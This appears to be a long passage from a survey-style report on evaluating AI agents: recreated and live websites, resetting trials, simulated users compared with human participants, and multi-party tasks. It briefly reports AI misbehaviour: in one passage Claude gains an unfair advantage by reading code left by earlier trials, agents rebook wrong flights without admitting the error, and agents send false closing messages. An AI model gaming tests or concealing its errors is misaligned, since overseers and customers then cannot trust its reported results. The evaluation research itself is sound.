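In 2026, several teams had coding agents write the sites. Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) produced 149 of them for *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*. They gave screenshots of a real site to a coding agent running on GPT-5.2, which wrote the pages, the server code, the database, scripts to start and reset the site, and a small programming library for reading its data. The agent then opened the site in a browser to find and fix functions that didn't work. Each site cost a few dollars, far less than paying people to write the code.

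A language model then wrote about 50 tasks for each site, 7,400 in total. Each task comes with a short program that computes the correct answer from the database. One task on a copied apartment site is to find the cheapest listing in Columbus, Ohio. The program runs that search through the library, which shows that the task is possible and gives the grader the correct answer.

Four graduate students checked a sample of 30. The sites looked convincing, averaging 4.7 out of 5 for appearance, and about 90% of their functions worked. Navigation and forms always worked, but search worked only 81% of the time, which would be a serious fault in a travel site. The students could carry out 90% of the tasks as described, and the automatic grader judged 76% correctly. Between about two-thirds and three-quarters of the sampled tasks were therefore usable as they stood, depending on how far the two kinds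 of fault overlapped.

The most common cause of wrong verdicts was the reset script. It refilled the database with random data but did not always reuse the *random seed*, the number that makes a random generator repeat its output. After a reset, the cheapest apartment in Columbus could be a different one, but the grader still expected the old answer. Chae and colleagues found that they could detect and fix these errors by rerunning the answer programs.

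Other teams put more human work into each site. For *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code write 65 linked websites from annotators' specifications. The researchers and annotators then reviewed every site and repaired it until it supported all its intended interactions, which allowed them to keep all 65. This took six annotators about a month at eight hours a week, and writing 369 tasks took another three months. When the team later tested its graders, it had 183 recorded human solutions that were still valid on the current sites and passed the task's check. Copied sites also change if their builders keep improving them, so a tester should record which version produced a score.

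### What clean copies leave out

Copied websites tend to work more reliably than live ones. To measure how much this can matter, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StressWeb*, had a coding agent build ten sites, checked and corrected them by hand, and then ran the same 149 tasks with six kinds of added problems, such as pop-ups, shifted layouts and clicks that randomly fail.

GPT-5.2 passed 55.5% of the checkpoints within the tasks on the clean sites, 39.8% with pop-ups, and 23.4% when some buttons needed a double click and the page gave no hint of this. All eight models, most of them from 2025, did worse under every kind of trouble, while the human testers passed every checkpoint in every condition. The researchers chose the amount of trouble (in one condition, 35% of actions failed), so the size of these drops is not an estimate of what happens on real travel sites. But the experiment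 shows that a score from a clean copy can overstate how well an agent would do on a live site.

A copy can also give a lower score than the live site. *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026) describes WebVoyager-Static, an offline version of WebVoyager, a 2024 test with 643 tasks on 15 live websites. Five models scored 12.8 to 33.1 percentage points lower on it than their developers had reported for the live test. One reason is that the offline version checks the database, which showed that in some runs that looked successful, the cart was empty or the agent had never submitted the booking. The sites and the grading both changed, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

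### Live sites without a purchase

On a live site, the tester doesn't have to build pages or make up flights, but an agent that completes the task would buy a real ticket.

One solution is to have the agent stop before the purchase. Logeswaran, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-Grained Evaluation*, did this in BookingArena, a set of 120 tasks on 20 travel sites, including Booking.com, Airbnb and Google Flights. Each site has two easy, two medium and two hard tasks. Easy tasks have about four conditions on average, medium tasks about five and hard tasks about seven. A request for a hotel in Paris from August 2 to 3, for example, has three conditions: the city, the arrival date and the departure date.

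When the agent stops, GPT-4o looks at a screenshot and the web address of the last page and decides which of the task's conditions are met. The agent passes if all of them are. OpenAI's Operator, in a version from March 2025, did best of the five agents, passing 33.0% of the tasks and meeting 68.7% of the conditions. Logeswaran and colleagues attribute much of the gap between those two figures to near misses with the calendar, such as choosing May 14 instead of May 15. Their own agent, a much smaller model trained on partly successful attempts, came second, passing 29.9% of the tasks. These agents are now well over a year old, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current agents perform.

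The weakness of this design is that the last page shows what the agent selected, not whether it could complete the reservation. In one car rental search on Momondo, a bot check stopped the agent, but the URL of the blocked page still contained the right place and dates, so the grader could credit the agent for them. BookingArena measures whether an agent can find and select the right offer, but doesn't test whether it can enter the names, pay and make the final click.

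### ClawBench: blocking the final request

*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) tests almost all of the remaining steps. It has 153 everyday tasks, such as ordering food, applying for a job and booking travel, on 144 live websites. The agent can go as far as making the final click, and software stops the resulting request before it reaches the website's server.

To prepare a task, a person completes it in the browser setup the agent will use and identifies the *terminal request*, the message from the browser to the server that would place the order. The person notes the request's address pattern, its type and the fields it must contain. During the agent's trial, software attached to the browser monitors all outgoing traffic, and when a request matches the pattern, it saves the contents and blocks the request. Everything else goes through, so the agent sees the site's real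 searches, logins and error messages. The agent acts for an invented user with personal details, a working email address and a fake credit card.

The saved request shows what the agent would have ordered, which for a flight could include the dates, the fare and the passenger's name. A language model then compares the agent's whole run with the person's run and decides whether the agent's run passed. Its decisions matched those of human reviewers in 85% to 93% of runs for the two models in the main comparison.

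The blocking worked in all 153 human runs. Zhang and colleagues also checked the other traffic from the agents' trials, including 177,687 requests that could in principle change something on a server. They read by hand the 464 that contained suspicious words such as "checkout" or "payment" and concluded that none had committed the agent to anything. This protection has to be kept up to date. If an airline redesigns its checkout and the terminal request no longer matches the stored pattern, the request will go through, and only the fake card will prevent the agent from buying a ticket.

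The method also limits which tasks the benchmark can contain. The team removed tasks with these features:

- they only looked something up;
- the site was unavailable or restricted to certain countries;
- they needed a paid subscription, or a real payment that the software could not safely intercept;
- the site insisted on a code sent to a phone or on a government ID;
- a single blocked request could not prevent all the irreversible effects.

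The last rule would exclude the Chicago to Pittsburgh trip if the agent had to buy the flights from an airline and the room from a hotel. Blocking the flight purchase would end the trial before the agent reached the hotel's site, and allowing it would buy a real ticket. The trip would qualify only if one site sold everything in a single checkout. Blocking the final click also prevents evaluators from seeing what would happen next, such as a declined card or a fare that has just sold out.

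Zhang and colleagues ran eight models in the same agent harness, with a limit of 30 minutes per task:

| Model | All 153 tasks | Travel tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 23.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% | 30.8% |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0% | 30.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | 7.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% | 15.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | 7.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3% | 0.0% |

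Of the 153 tasks, 68 were not solved by any model. The travel column covers only 13 tasks, so Sonnet's 23.1% is three passes and the leaders' 30.8% is four. A more detailed table in the paper's appendix lists Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash at only 15% each on travel, or two passes. These figures aren't enough to rank agents on travel tasks.

Many failures came from the live setting. In a sample of 26 failed Sonnet runs, eight ran into a site's bot defences, and seven stopped before the final submission. In one of those seven, the agent put the right skincare products in a cart and stopped after typing the address. GPT-5.4 usually gave up early, with a median of four tool calls per task.

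A pass on ClawBench doesn't always mean that the agent reached the final request. The software blocked a final request in 111 of the 1,224 runs, but the reported success rates add up to about 215 passes, so at least 100 passing runs must have ended without one. The grading rules allow this in some cases, for example if all the earlier steps were correct but the site requires a phone number that the agent doesn't have. This is fair to the agent, but it means that a run can pass even though the user's task wasn't completed.

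The published results cover only these eight models, all from before May 2026, and later models probably do better. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 9.8% of tasks on ClawBench, which uses live sites, and 48.0% on WebArena-Pro, which uses copied sites, in the OpenCode harness. This comparison is rough because the tasks, harnesses and grading rules also differ, so the live sites may account for only part of the gap.

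### How live tests decay

A test on live sites starts to go out of date as soon as it is published. In WebVoyager, for example, Logeswaran and colleagues removed 55 of the 643 tasks from their evaluation because they were no longer possible, and changed the dates in others, such as a request for holiday deals in Mexico in December 2024. By October 2026, Pham-Dinh and colleagues had kept only 536 tasks, removing those that were impossible or unreachable from their network.

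An apparent improvement in WebVoyager scores between 2024 and 2026 may therefore come only from the choice of tasks. For example, an agent that passes the same 300 tasks both times scores 47% on the full set and 56% on the reduced one. New dates can also change a task's difficulty. The same date falls one or two days later in the week the following year, so a Friday departure moves to Saturday or Sunday, with different flights and prices.

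Results on live sites also depend on where the tester connects from. *WebFovea* (2026), which presents a web agent, reports that 16 of the 100 sites in a public set of live tasks were unreachable from its developers' network. If a tester counts tasks on unreachable sites as failures, the score partly measures the internet connection.

Test designers can slow the decay by choosing tasks that don't depend on the date or on any one site. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) takes this approach for research tasks. The researchers also promise to check 23 web addresses and 20 tasks whose answers come from websites, by hand and at regular intervals. They publish every change as a new version and keep the old ones, so readers can tell which test produced an old score. Booking tasks always depend on dates and particular sites, so they need even more upkeep. A tester can reduce the problem by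 running the old and new agents on the same days and comparing them only with each other.

### Starting every trial clean

Suppose the first trial books the last two morning seats that fit the budget, and the reset fails. The next agent cannot find a valid trip and unfairly gets a zero. If the first trial had instead booked the right trip for the same traveller, the next agent could pass without doing anything, because the grader would find the earlier reservation in the database. Anthropic saw a subtler version of this in some internal tests, where Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the code history left by earlier trials.

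Leftover state also makes task order matter. Kerboua and colleagues point out that WebArena and two later tests in its style, VisualWebArena and WebChoreArena, carry changes over from one task to the next. An agent that deletes a record in task 12 may make task 40 impossible, but an agent that skipped task 12 would not have this problem.

*Isolation* means that nothing one trial does can affect another. WebArena-Pro uses a fresh container for each task. Pham-Dinh and colleagues use one shared set of data, about four million records, and store each trial's changes in a separate layer on top. Many agents can work at once from the same starting point, and resetting a trial only requires discarding its layer. In WebPageBench, every trial has its own web address, application state and event log.

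The browser and the agent need a clean start too. A saved cookie can leave the agent logged in as the previous customer, with that customer's cart. Some agents also keep a memory between tasks. Emelyanov and colleagues tested one agent with a fresh memory for each task and with a memory that carried over, and listed these as separate configurations. Carrying memory over is the right approach if the product itself keeps a memory between customers, since a test that erases it would measure a different product.

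On live sites, a tester can isolate the agent's side of each run but not the site's server. ClawBench gives every run a new container, an empty browser profile and a new email address. But an account that the agent registers remains on the company's server, and a half-filled cart may too. A site may also treat the hundredth visit from the same network differently from the first.

On simulated and copied sites, testers can catch many failed resets by running the grader on the starting state before every trial. If the grader already detects a flight to Pittsburgh, the environment is not clean. Pham-Dinh and colleagues apply a similar rule when they generate training examples, keeping an attempt only if the success condition is false at the start and true at the end.

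## Simulating the person who gives the task

A software travel agent has to talk to a traveller, but a company that runs thousands of trials can't hire a person for each one. Most tests of customer-facing agents therefore use a simulated user, as τ-bench does for Mia Li. A language model plays the user and writes each message from its private instructions and the conversation so far. These messages determine what information the agent gets and when, so a fault in the simulated user can change the agent's score.

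### What the instructions contain

For the Chicago to Pittsburgh trip, the instructions could look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | Book two flights and a hotel |
| Facts to give at the start | Chicago to Pittsburgh, leaving June 21, three nights |
| Facts to give only when asked | Morning flights, at least three stars, $1,200 for everything, name, date of birth |
| Facts the traveller doesn't know | Flight numbers, hotel names, prices |
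| Persona | Short sentences, no small talk |
| Reaction to mistakes | Points out the mistake but doesn't suggest a fix |
| Stopping rule | Stops when the agent confirms the whole trip, refuses or hands over to a person |

Wang and colleagues wrote three personas for CRAB-Bench. The terse traveller answers with as little as possible, the neutral one is polite and efficient, and the impatient one becomes curt when the agent makes errors or asks too many questions. Under a separate instruction, the traveller corrects the agent's mistakes in a few words, such as "No, wrong dates", and doesn't apologise or suggest an alternative.

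The stopping rule limits what a test can measure. Chen (2026) points out in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* that τ-bench's simulated user sends its stop signal only when its goal is satisfied, so it can't lose interest and leave. The later τ²-bench also lets the conversation end when the user is transferred to human staff or when the conversation goes beyond what the instructions cover. The tester also needs to cap the number of messages in case neither side stops.

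### One fact at the wrong time

Suppose the database has morning flights for $350 each way and two suitable hotels, one for $450 and one for $620. The traveller opens with "Chicago to Pittsburgh, June 21, three nights. Flights and a hotel." The agent asks when she likes to fly and what kind of hotel she wants, and she answers, "Mornings. Three stars or better." It asks if she has a budget, and she says, "$1,200 for everything." The agent offers the flights and the cheaper hotel for a total of $1,150, she agrees, and the trial passes.

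A second agent books the $620 hotel without asking about money or quoting a total first. The trip costs $1,320 and the trial fails, so the test detects the agent's carelessness.

If the simulated user volunteers the budget in its first message, the second agent probably passes too, and both agents get the same score. If the simulated user invents a fact, the careful agent can fail. For example, the agent might ask whether the $1,200 has to cover the hotel, and the simulated user might reply that her employer is paying for it, though nothing in the instructions supports this. The agent then books the $620 hotel, as its customer would want, and gets a zero because the grader still counts all three prices toward the budget.

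### How often simulators break their instructions

*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, September 2026) measured how often this happens. Seven models took turns as the simulated user on 375 τ-bench-style tasks in telecom, airline, retail and banking, and the agent was always GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote four to eight yes-or-no criteria for each task from the private instructions. A second model reviewed the criteria, and Opus 4.8 then graded the conversations against them. A simulator counted as obedient in a trial only if it met every criterion that applied.

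| Simulated user | Trials GPT-5.5 passed | Trials with an obedient simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.6% | 86.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.4% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 77.9% | 61.2% |
| Gemma-31B | 73.7% | 84.5% |
| Gemma-26B | 72.0% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 72.0% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 64.4% | 59.9% |

The same agent's score varied by 15.2 percentage points depending on which model played its customer. Half of that spread comes from the runs with GPT-5.4-mini as the customer. Without them, the scores range from 72.0% to 79.6%.

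The simulated user committed at least one violation in 24.4% of the trials that the agent passed. The most common violation was volunteering information. In one telecom trial that the agent passed, the simulated customer gave a name and phone number in the opening message. In another, the customer claimed to be turning off Airplane Mode but never called the tool that does it, so the phone stayed in Airplane Mode.

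When the simulated customer volunteered facts, the agent's pass rate fell by only about 4 points on average, and in many comparisons it rose. But in successful trials with such a customer, the agent made about one fewer tool call, so it had done less of the work that the task was meant to test. A tester who looks only at the pass rate will miss this. Simulators abandoned or changed their goal less often, but when they did, the pass rate fell by about 52 points.

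Jain and Sandhu ran each task once per simulator, and only one person audited a sample of the criteria. The grading also missed some violations, since 23 of the 54 telecom trials in which the simulated user skipped a required action still met every criterion. Even a simulator that follows its instructions may not behave like a person. Real customers often say too much in their first message or forget what they were going to ask for.

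### The same 165 tasks with people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 adults in the United States play the user in τ-bench to find out how real people behave. The participants, recruited through a paid research site, read a task's instructions, chatted with an agent running on GPT-5.2, ended the conversation when they thought it was finished, and filled in a survey. Three separate groups each covered all 165 airline and retail tasks, producing 495 conversations. The team then ran 31 language models as the simulated user on the same tasks with the same agent.

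The agent passed 63.6% of the trials with people. Its pass rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models playing the user, up to 77.8%. It was below 63.6% with four models trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation. Zhou and colleagues attribute these lower scores to the four models' trouble following complex instructions, because they didn't behave more like people than the general-purpose models did.

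The paper, which first appeared in March 2026, describes four differences in behaviour:

- The simulators were wordier and more polite. People sent messages of three words or fewer 29% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 1% of the time. GPT-4o put a polite phrase in 49% of its messages, people in 15%.
- They packed in more details. UserLM-8B, one of the models trained to imitate users, gave 4.8 identifiers per message, such as order numbers and email addresses, compared with 2.6 for people.
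- They expressed doubt at the wrong rate. GPT-4o hedged in 14.6% of its messages, twice as often as people, while UserLM-8B hedged in 3.0%.
- They were more accommodating when things went badly. GPT-4o proposed a different approach in 19.1% of its messages and people in 8.4%, and people used more accusing language.

The team counted these features by matching words and patterns, and did not check whether the messages counted for the last feature followed a mistake by the agent. The difference is clear in one airline task, where the agent and the customer were looking at the wrong reservation. The participant wrote "Wrong reservation" and repeated it. GPT-4o apologised, asked for help finding the right one, and told the agent to add three bags to the booking it had found.

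More capable models did not reliably simulate users more realistically. Zhou and colleagues combined behaviour, outcomes and survey answers into an index from 0 to 100. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored highest among the models at 76.0, while Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2. Comparing the groups of people with one another gave a score of 92.7.

### When the score and the customer disagree

The survey asked participants whether the agent had completed their task, and their answers barely matched τ-bench's automatic score. They judged 70.6% of the failed trials successful, about the same as the 67% for passed trials. They judged the other 33% of passed trials unsuccessful or only partly successful. If 63.6% of all 495 conversations passed, participants' answers differed from the score in about 230 conversations.

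The customers' answers were not always correct. In the survey, customers could answer that the company's policy had prevented the task and that the agent had explained this clearly. The automatic score passed 81% of the trials with that answer, so the 33% probably includes correct refusals that left the customer without what they wanted. Some customers may also have believed a false closing message, as in the failures Advani counted.

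The automatic state check can also be wrong. Later audits found errors in many of the original airline tasks, and because of these errors an agent can fail even when it served its customer well. A tester who runs trials with people should record the participants' verdicts alongside the result of the state check and read the conversations where the two differ.

### Errors that an average hides

In a smaller comparison published in January 2026, Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and changed only the model that played the user. The agent passed 67.0% of the trials with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the user and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each figure is an average of three runs, which varied by about 3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

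They then compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on 18 of the tasks. To cover easy and hard tasks equally, they ran every task five times with GPT-4o as both the agent and the simulated user. They chose three tasks that the agent completed in none of the five runs, three that it completed in one, and so on up to five. This made the average success rate with simulated users exactly 50%. With the American participants, it was 45.2%.

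Those averages are fairly close, but the errors on particular tasks were larger. To measure them, the team adapted a statistic called expected calibration error:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_i w_i \,\lvert h_i - s_i \rvert$$

Here $h_i$ is the agent's success rate with people on tasks of difficulty level $i$, $s_i$ is its success rate with simulated users, and $w_i$ is the share of the human conversations at that level. Suppose half of a company's tasks are easy and half are hard. With simulated users, its agent passes 80% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones. With people it passes 65% and 35%. Both averages are 50%, but the calibration error is $0.5 \times 15 + 0.5 \times 15 = 15$ percentage points.

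For the American participants, the measured error was 15.1 points, with simulation underestimating the agent's success rate on some tasks and overestimating it on others. The agent never passed the hardest tasks with simulated users, but it passed them 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks it passed 60% of the time with simulated users, it passed only 39.0% of the time with people. The average gap at these two levels is $(30.8 + 21.0)/2 = 25.9$ points.

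Some of this error probably comes from how the team sorted the tasks. A task that the agent passes 20% of the time has a $0.8^5$, or 33%, chance of failing all five runs and being placed in the 0% group. If the team had run the same simulator again, the hardest group would probably have scored above 0% and the easiest below 100%. Using a fresh set of simulated runs for the comparison would have removed this effect.

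The error also depended on who the customer was. The agent passed 50.6% of the trials with white participants who mostly spoke Standard American English, and 39.4% with Black participants who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English. The calibration errors were 11.7 and 20.3 points, respectively. Among participants aged 55 or over, the gap in success grew to almost 19 points, though only 22 people in the African American Vernacular English group were that age. The difference between these groups remained statistically significant after the team accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, but the study design cannot separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups. Differences among participants from the other countries were smaller and could be due to chance.

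### Reading the two studies together

Zhou and colleagues found that most simulators make an agent look better than it is, while Seshadri and colleagues found errors in both directions. The choice of tasks can explain much of this apparent disagreement. The 18 tasks were balanced by design, so overestimates on easier tasks and underestimates on the hardest ones partly cancelled out. The full retail set is easier, and GPT-4o passed 67.8% of it when GPT-4o also played the user. A set with more easy tasks gives the overestimates more weight, so the overall score is too high.

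The larger study also shows that a simulator can score poorly for human-like behaviour and still predict how often the agent succeeds with people. This was true of both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When Claude simulated the user, the calibration error was 8.1 points, the same as between one group of people and the others. With Gemini, it was 8.6 points.

Each study had one main agent, GPT-5.2 in the 451-person study and GPT-4o in the smaller one. Both used the original τ-bench tasks, which have known faults. Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison of five simulators with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent and got nearly the same ranking, but people never talked to that agent. All the conversations were in English.

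The participants were also playing a role. They had to learn someone else's task from a paragraph of instructions, and some got it wrong. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators, and attributed 62.2% of the failures with people to the user, compared with 40.0% of those with simulators. Misread instructions may therefore explain part of the lower score with people. A traveller booking her own trip would have no instructions to misread, though she could make other mistakes, such as giving the wrong date.

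Chen studied customers who were free not to buy, using 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and users of a Chinese matchmaking service. Of these conversations, 793 ended in a payment. At several points in a conversation, Chen gave a simulator the real messages so far and had it write the customer's next one. Another model labelled the real and simulated messages by how close the customer seemed to buying.

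The simulator was close to reality for customers who later paid. Among customers who never paid, 25.1% of real messages expressed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones, and 21.9% of real messages seemed to weigh up the offer, compared with 40.1% of simulated ones. Where real customers said they were busy and stopped replying, simulated ones asked about the price.

This evidence comes from one sales service in one country, and someone who needs to change a ticket has more reason to stay in the conversation. But a traveller who hears that her trip costs $1,320 may well say she'll think about it and never return. Simulated users who always want to book can't show a company how many enquiries become bookings.

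### Travellers who help less

Wang and colleagues used the four differences from the larger study to write more realistic travellers for CRAB-Bench. They tested four agents with a standard cooperative user and with the realistic one, both played by Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Agent | Cooperative user | Realistic user | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 75% | 61% | 19% |
| GLM-5 | 64% | 44% | 31% |
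| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 32% | 38% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 45% | 20% | 57% |

The falls were between 14 and 25 percentage points and came almost entirely from incorrect bookings. The share of trials with correct bookings fell by 17% to 39% in relative terms, but the agents did about as well as before on the checks of what they told the traveller. They also cancelled more bookings, which suggests that they acted on an incomplete request, then had to undo it. Yet they admitted mistakes less often. An agent might book the wrong flight, cancel it and book another without mentioning the error.

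The team names the rule about withholding details as the most damaging of the four behaviours. But the terse communication style reportedly lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate on the hardest tasks from 48% to 20%. Impatient travellers did not lower the success rate, perhaps because they told the agent plainly when it had made an error.

Withholding details seems to matter more here than in UserProxyBench, where volunteering them hardly changed the pass rate. This may be because a customer-service agent has to ask for details such as a name or order number before it can do anything, but a travel agent can book a room without asking about the budget, in which case it learns the budget only if the traveller mentions it.

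These results show that the four agents depend on a helpful customer. They do not show how the agents would perform with real customers, because Wang and colleagues did not run the tasks with people. Their realistic traveller may be harder to serve than most, because its instructions forbid it to offer anything that would help the agent recover from an error. In a quarter of the trials with wrong or missing bookings, the main cause was the simulated user giving up early.

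### Callers with noise and interruptions

An agent on the phone also has to hear the caller correctly. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) turns 278 τ²-bench tasks into telephone calls. GPT-4.1 writes what the caller says, including fillers such as "um", and a speech program reads it aloud in one of seven voices. Software then adds street noise, coughs or a barking dog and lowers the audio quality to that of a phone line. Every two seconds, a language model decides whether the caller should interrupt the agent or murmur "mm-hmm".

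The simulation runs the call in slices of 200 milliseconds and can pause between them, so testers can use a slower, more capable model as the caller without creating silences on the line. The simulated caller reads a transcript of the agent's speech, so it never mishears anything.

The team tested voice models from OpenAI, Google and xAI released between December 2025 and February 2026. The models passed 31% to 51% of the tasks with clear American speech and no interruptions, and 26% to 38% with noise, varied accents and interruptions. GPT-5 passed 85% of the same tasks in writing.

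On the retail tasks, the team added each difficulty separately. Accents lowered the average score by 10 points, interruptions and other turn-taking by 7, and noise by 4. The effects varied widely between models. For example, accents lowered the score of xAI's model by 18 points and Google's by only 1. The accents came from synthetic voices, so these results are only a rough guide to how real speakers would fare.

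Many calls failed at the first step, when the agent misheard a name or email address even after the caller had spelled it letter by letter. Two reviewers traced 14 of 91 failed calls to an error by the simulated caller. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated caller is more patient than a real one and has a perfect memory. They leave a comparison with human callers to future work.

Those scores are already out of date. According to Sierra's *𝜏-voice*, a later post about the same benchmark, the best voice result rose from 30% for an OpenAI model from August 2025 to 67% for an xAI model from April 2026. Sierra attributes the most recent increase to a voice model that reasons before it acts.

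### Why a better prompt may not be enough

Zhou and colleagues prompted a GPT-5-mini simulator to behave more like a person on 50 tasks, and it became less like one overall. The prompt asked it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. The similarity index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points. The share of polite messages did fall from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on the same tasks. But the simulator had expressed uncertainty about as often as people before the change, and afterward it did so twice as often.

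Seshadri and colleagues made a much smaller change, asking GPT-4o to use polite phrases sparingly, which made the simulator more like some groups of customers and less like others. The calibration error fell for speakers of African American Vernacular English and for participants from India and Kenya, but rose for speakers of Standard American English and for participants from Nigeria. Giving the simulated user a name and a city from a particular country lowered the error by 7.9 points for India but raised it by 8.6 for Kenya.

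More elaborate methods have helped only in some cases. Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, trained a system on about 170,000 conversations to produce personas for simulated users. They compared it with other methods on 483 of the human conversations from the 451-person study. When Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite simulated the user without a persona, the agent's success rate differed by 21 points from its rate with people. The new personas reduced this gap to 12 points. But they widened the gap from 21 points to more than 30 with the older Llama 3.1 8B, and barely changed it with GPT-5.4 Mini.

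An older persona method made Gemini's messages harder to tell from a person's, but moved its success rate further from the human rate, leaving a gap of 34 points. Kantharuban and Mueller therefore recommend comparing a simulator's outcomes directly with people's, however human it sounds.

Overall measures of realism can also miss serious faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (November 2026), Zhou, Hsu and colleagues deliberately broke a simulated user in ten ways, for example by changing its goal or telling it to accept faulty work, and checked whether published quality measures gave the broken versions lower scores. The behavioural part of the index from the 451-person study detected none of the ten faults, and the best of the other three published sets detected six. Their own set detected all ten, but they had designed both the faults and the measures. They worked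 with people building apps and documents, so results for customer service may differ. None of the six simulators they compared was best at all three of ranking agents, matching users in general and matching the individual user.

### Running a smaller set with people

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and then having people complete a smaller set of the same tasks. The set should cover every domain and include easy and hard tasks. Researchers should then report whether the ranking of agents and the main conclusions stay the same.

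A company with 200 simulated trips might choose 30 and give each to three people, for 90 conversations per version of its agent. The people should get the same facts as the simulated traveller, and the agent, the database and the grader should stay the same. If the company sorts the trips by difficulty, it should use earlier simulated runs to sort them and new ones to compare with the people's conversations. The participants should resemble its customers in age, dialect and first language, and they should phone in if customers do.

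Someone should also read the records of failed trials and note who caused each failure. If participants misread their instructions, the company can rewrite the instructions and repeat the trials. If a traveller said "mornings" and the agent booked a flight at noon, the company needs to improve the agent.

Ninety conversations are enough to reveal a large error in the simulated scores but too few to confirm a difference of two or three points between versions. If the new version beats the old one by ten points with simulated travellers but loses to it with people, the company needs more conversations with people before it releases the new version.

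## Adding other participants: users with tools, colleagues and sellers' agents

Booking a real trip can involve more than an agent and a traveller who answers its questions. The traveller may have to approve the payment in her banking app, her manager may have to authorise the cost, and the hotel may reply through its own agent. An agent that books well on its own can still fail when it depends on what these others know or do.

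To add such a participant to a test, the tester has to give it a goal, private information, tools and limits. For the Chicago to Pittsburgh trip, they could look like this:

| Participant | Goal | Private information | Tools | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller | Get the trip she asked for | Her cards and their balances | Read her wallet, approve a payment | Can't search or book |
| Manager | Keep travel costs down | What is left of the travel budget | Approve or reject a trip | Can't approve more than the budget allows |
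| Hotel's agent | Sell a room at a good price | Free rooms, lowest acceptable price | Make an offer, confirm a booking | Can't sell a room twice or go below the lowest price |

A hotel's agent needs a goal, private information, tools and limits on what it does. Without a goal, it may accept any price, and without private information, it gives the travel agent no reason to ask it anything. If it has no tools, it can promise to hold a room but can't record the hold in the database. If it has no limits, it may do the travel agent's work. CRAB-Bench includes some of these features. Wang and colleagues gave the simulated traveller seven tools and a private database of her wallet and cards, so the agent has to get payment details from her.

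### A customer who has to act

τ²-bench, released in June 2025, added a telecom domain in which the customer and the agent each control part of the system, an arrangement that Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) call dual control. The agent has 13 tools for the phone company's records, including one that enables roaming. The simulated customer has 30 tools for a simulated phone, which the agent can't see or change. If mobile data isn't working, the agent may have to ask the customer to read the status bar, learn that airplane mode is on, and ask her to turn it off.

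A program combined small faults into 2,285 tasks. Each fault comes with code that causes it, tool calls that repair it, and code that checks whether the phone works again. For each task, the program confirmed that the checks pass only after every repair. The researchers selected 114 of these tasks, with two to nine faults each.

They then ran the telecom tasks in three versions:

| Version | What the agent receives | Who controls the phone |
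|---|---|---|
| Default | The customer's messages | The customer |
| No user | A ticket with the problem and the criteria for success | The agent |
| Known plan | The tool calls that solve the problem | The customer |

When the researchers added the customer, GPT-4.1's success rate fell by 18 percentage points and o4-mini's by 25. GPT-4.1 passed 34% of the tasks in the default version, which includes the customer, so it must have passed about 52% when it controlled everything itself. Its failure rate therefore rose from about 48% to 66%. The paper describes coordination as the critical bottleneck, but most of GPT-4.1's failures can be explained without the customer.

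The comparison isolates the effect of working through another person, but that effect has several parts. The agent has to find out what the problem is, which the ticket would have stated, and then explain each step. The simulated customer can also make mistakes. Annotators found that these prevented success in three of 50 telecom conversations, or 6%, so they could account for up to a third of GPT-4.1's drop. The known-plan version measures how much worse an agent does when it has to work out the repair itself. Both models did better with the plan, and o4-mini improved more.

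Tools also seem to make a simulated customer more reliable, because the phone's state determines what the status bar shows and the language model doesn't have to invent it. The customer made an error in 16% of telecom conversations, compared with 40% in retail and 47% in airline.

The 2025 scores are out of date. Wang and colleagues cite a score of 98.2% on the telecom tasks for GLM-5, an early-2026 model, so the tasks leave little room to measure further improvement.

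### Colleagues who hold the information

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates a software company with its own code repository, file storage, project tracker and chat program. The agent acts as an employee and is given 175 tasks in areas such as engineering, finance and human resources. Some tasks require information from simulated colleagues. Claude 3.5 Sonnet plays each colleague, using a profile with a name, a role and responsibilities. In one finance task, the agent fills in part of a US tax form and has to ask the finance director about two ambiguous questions.

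Each task has checkpoints worth a number of points. Filling in the 16 answers on the tax form correctly earns five points, and contacting the right director earns three. An agent's score for a task combines its share of the points with a bonus for finishing:

$$S_{\text{partial}} = 0.5 \times \frac{\text{points earned}}{\text{points available}} + 0.5 \times S_{\text{full}}$$

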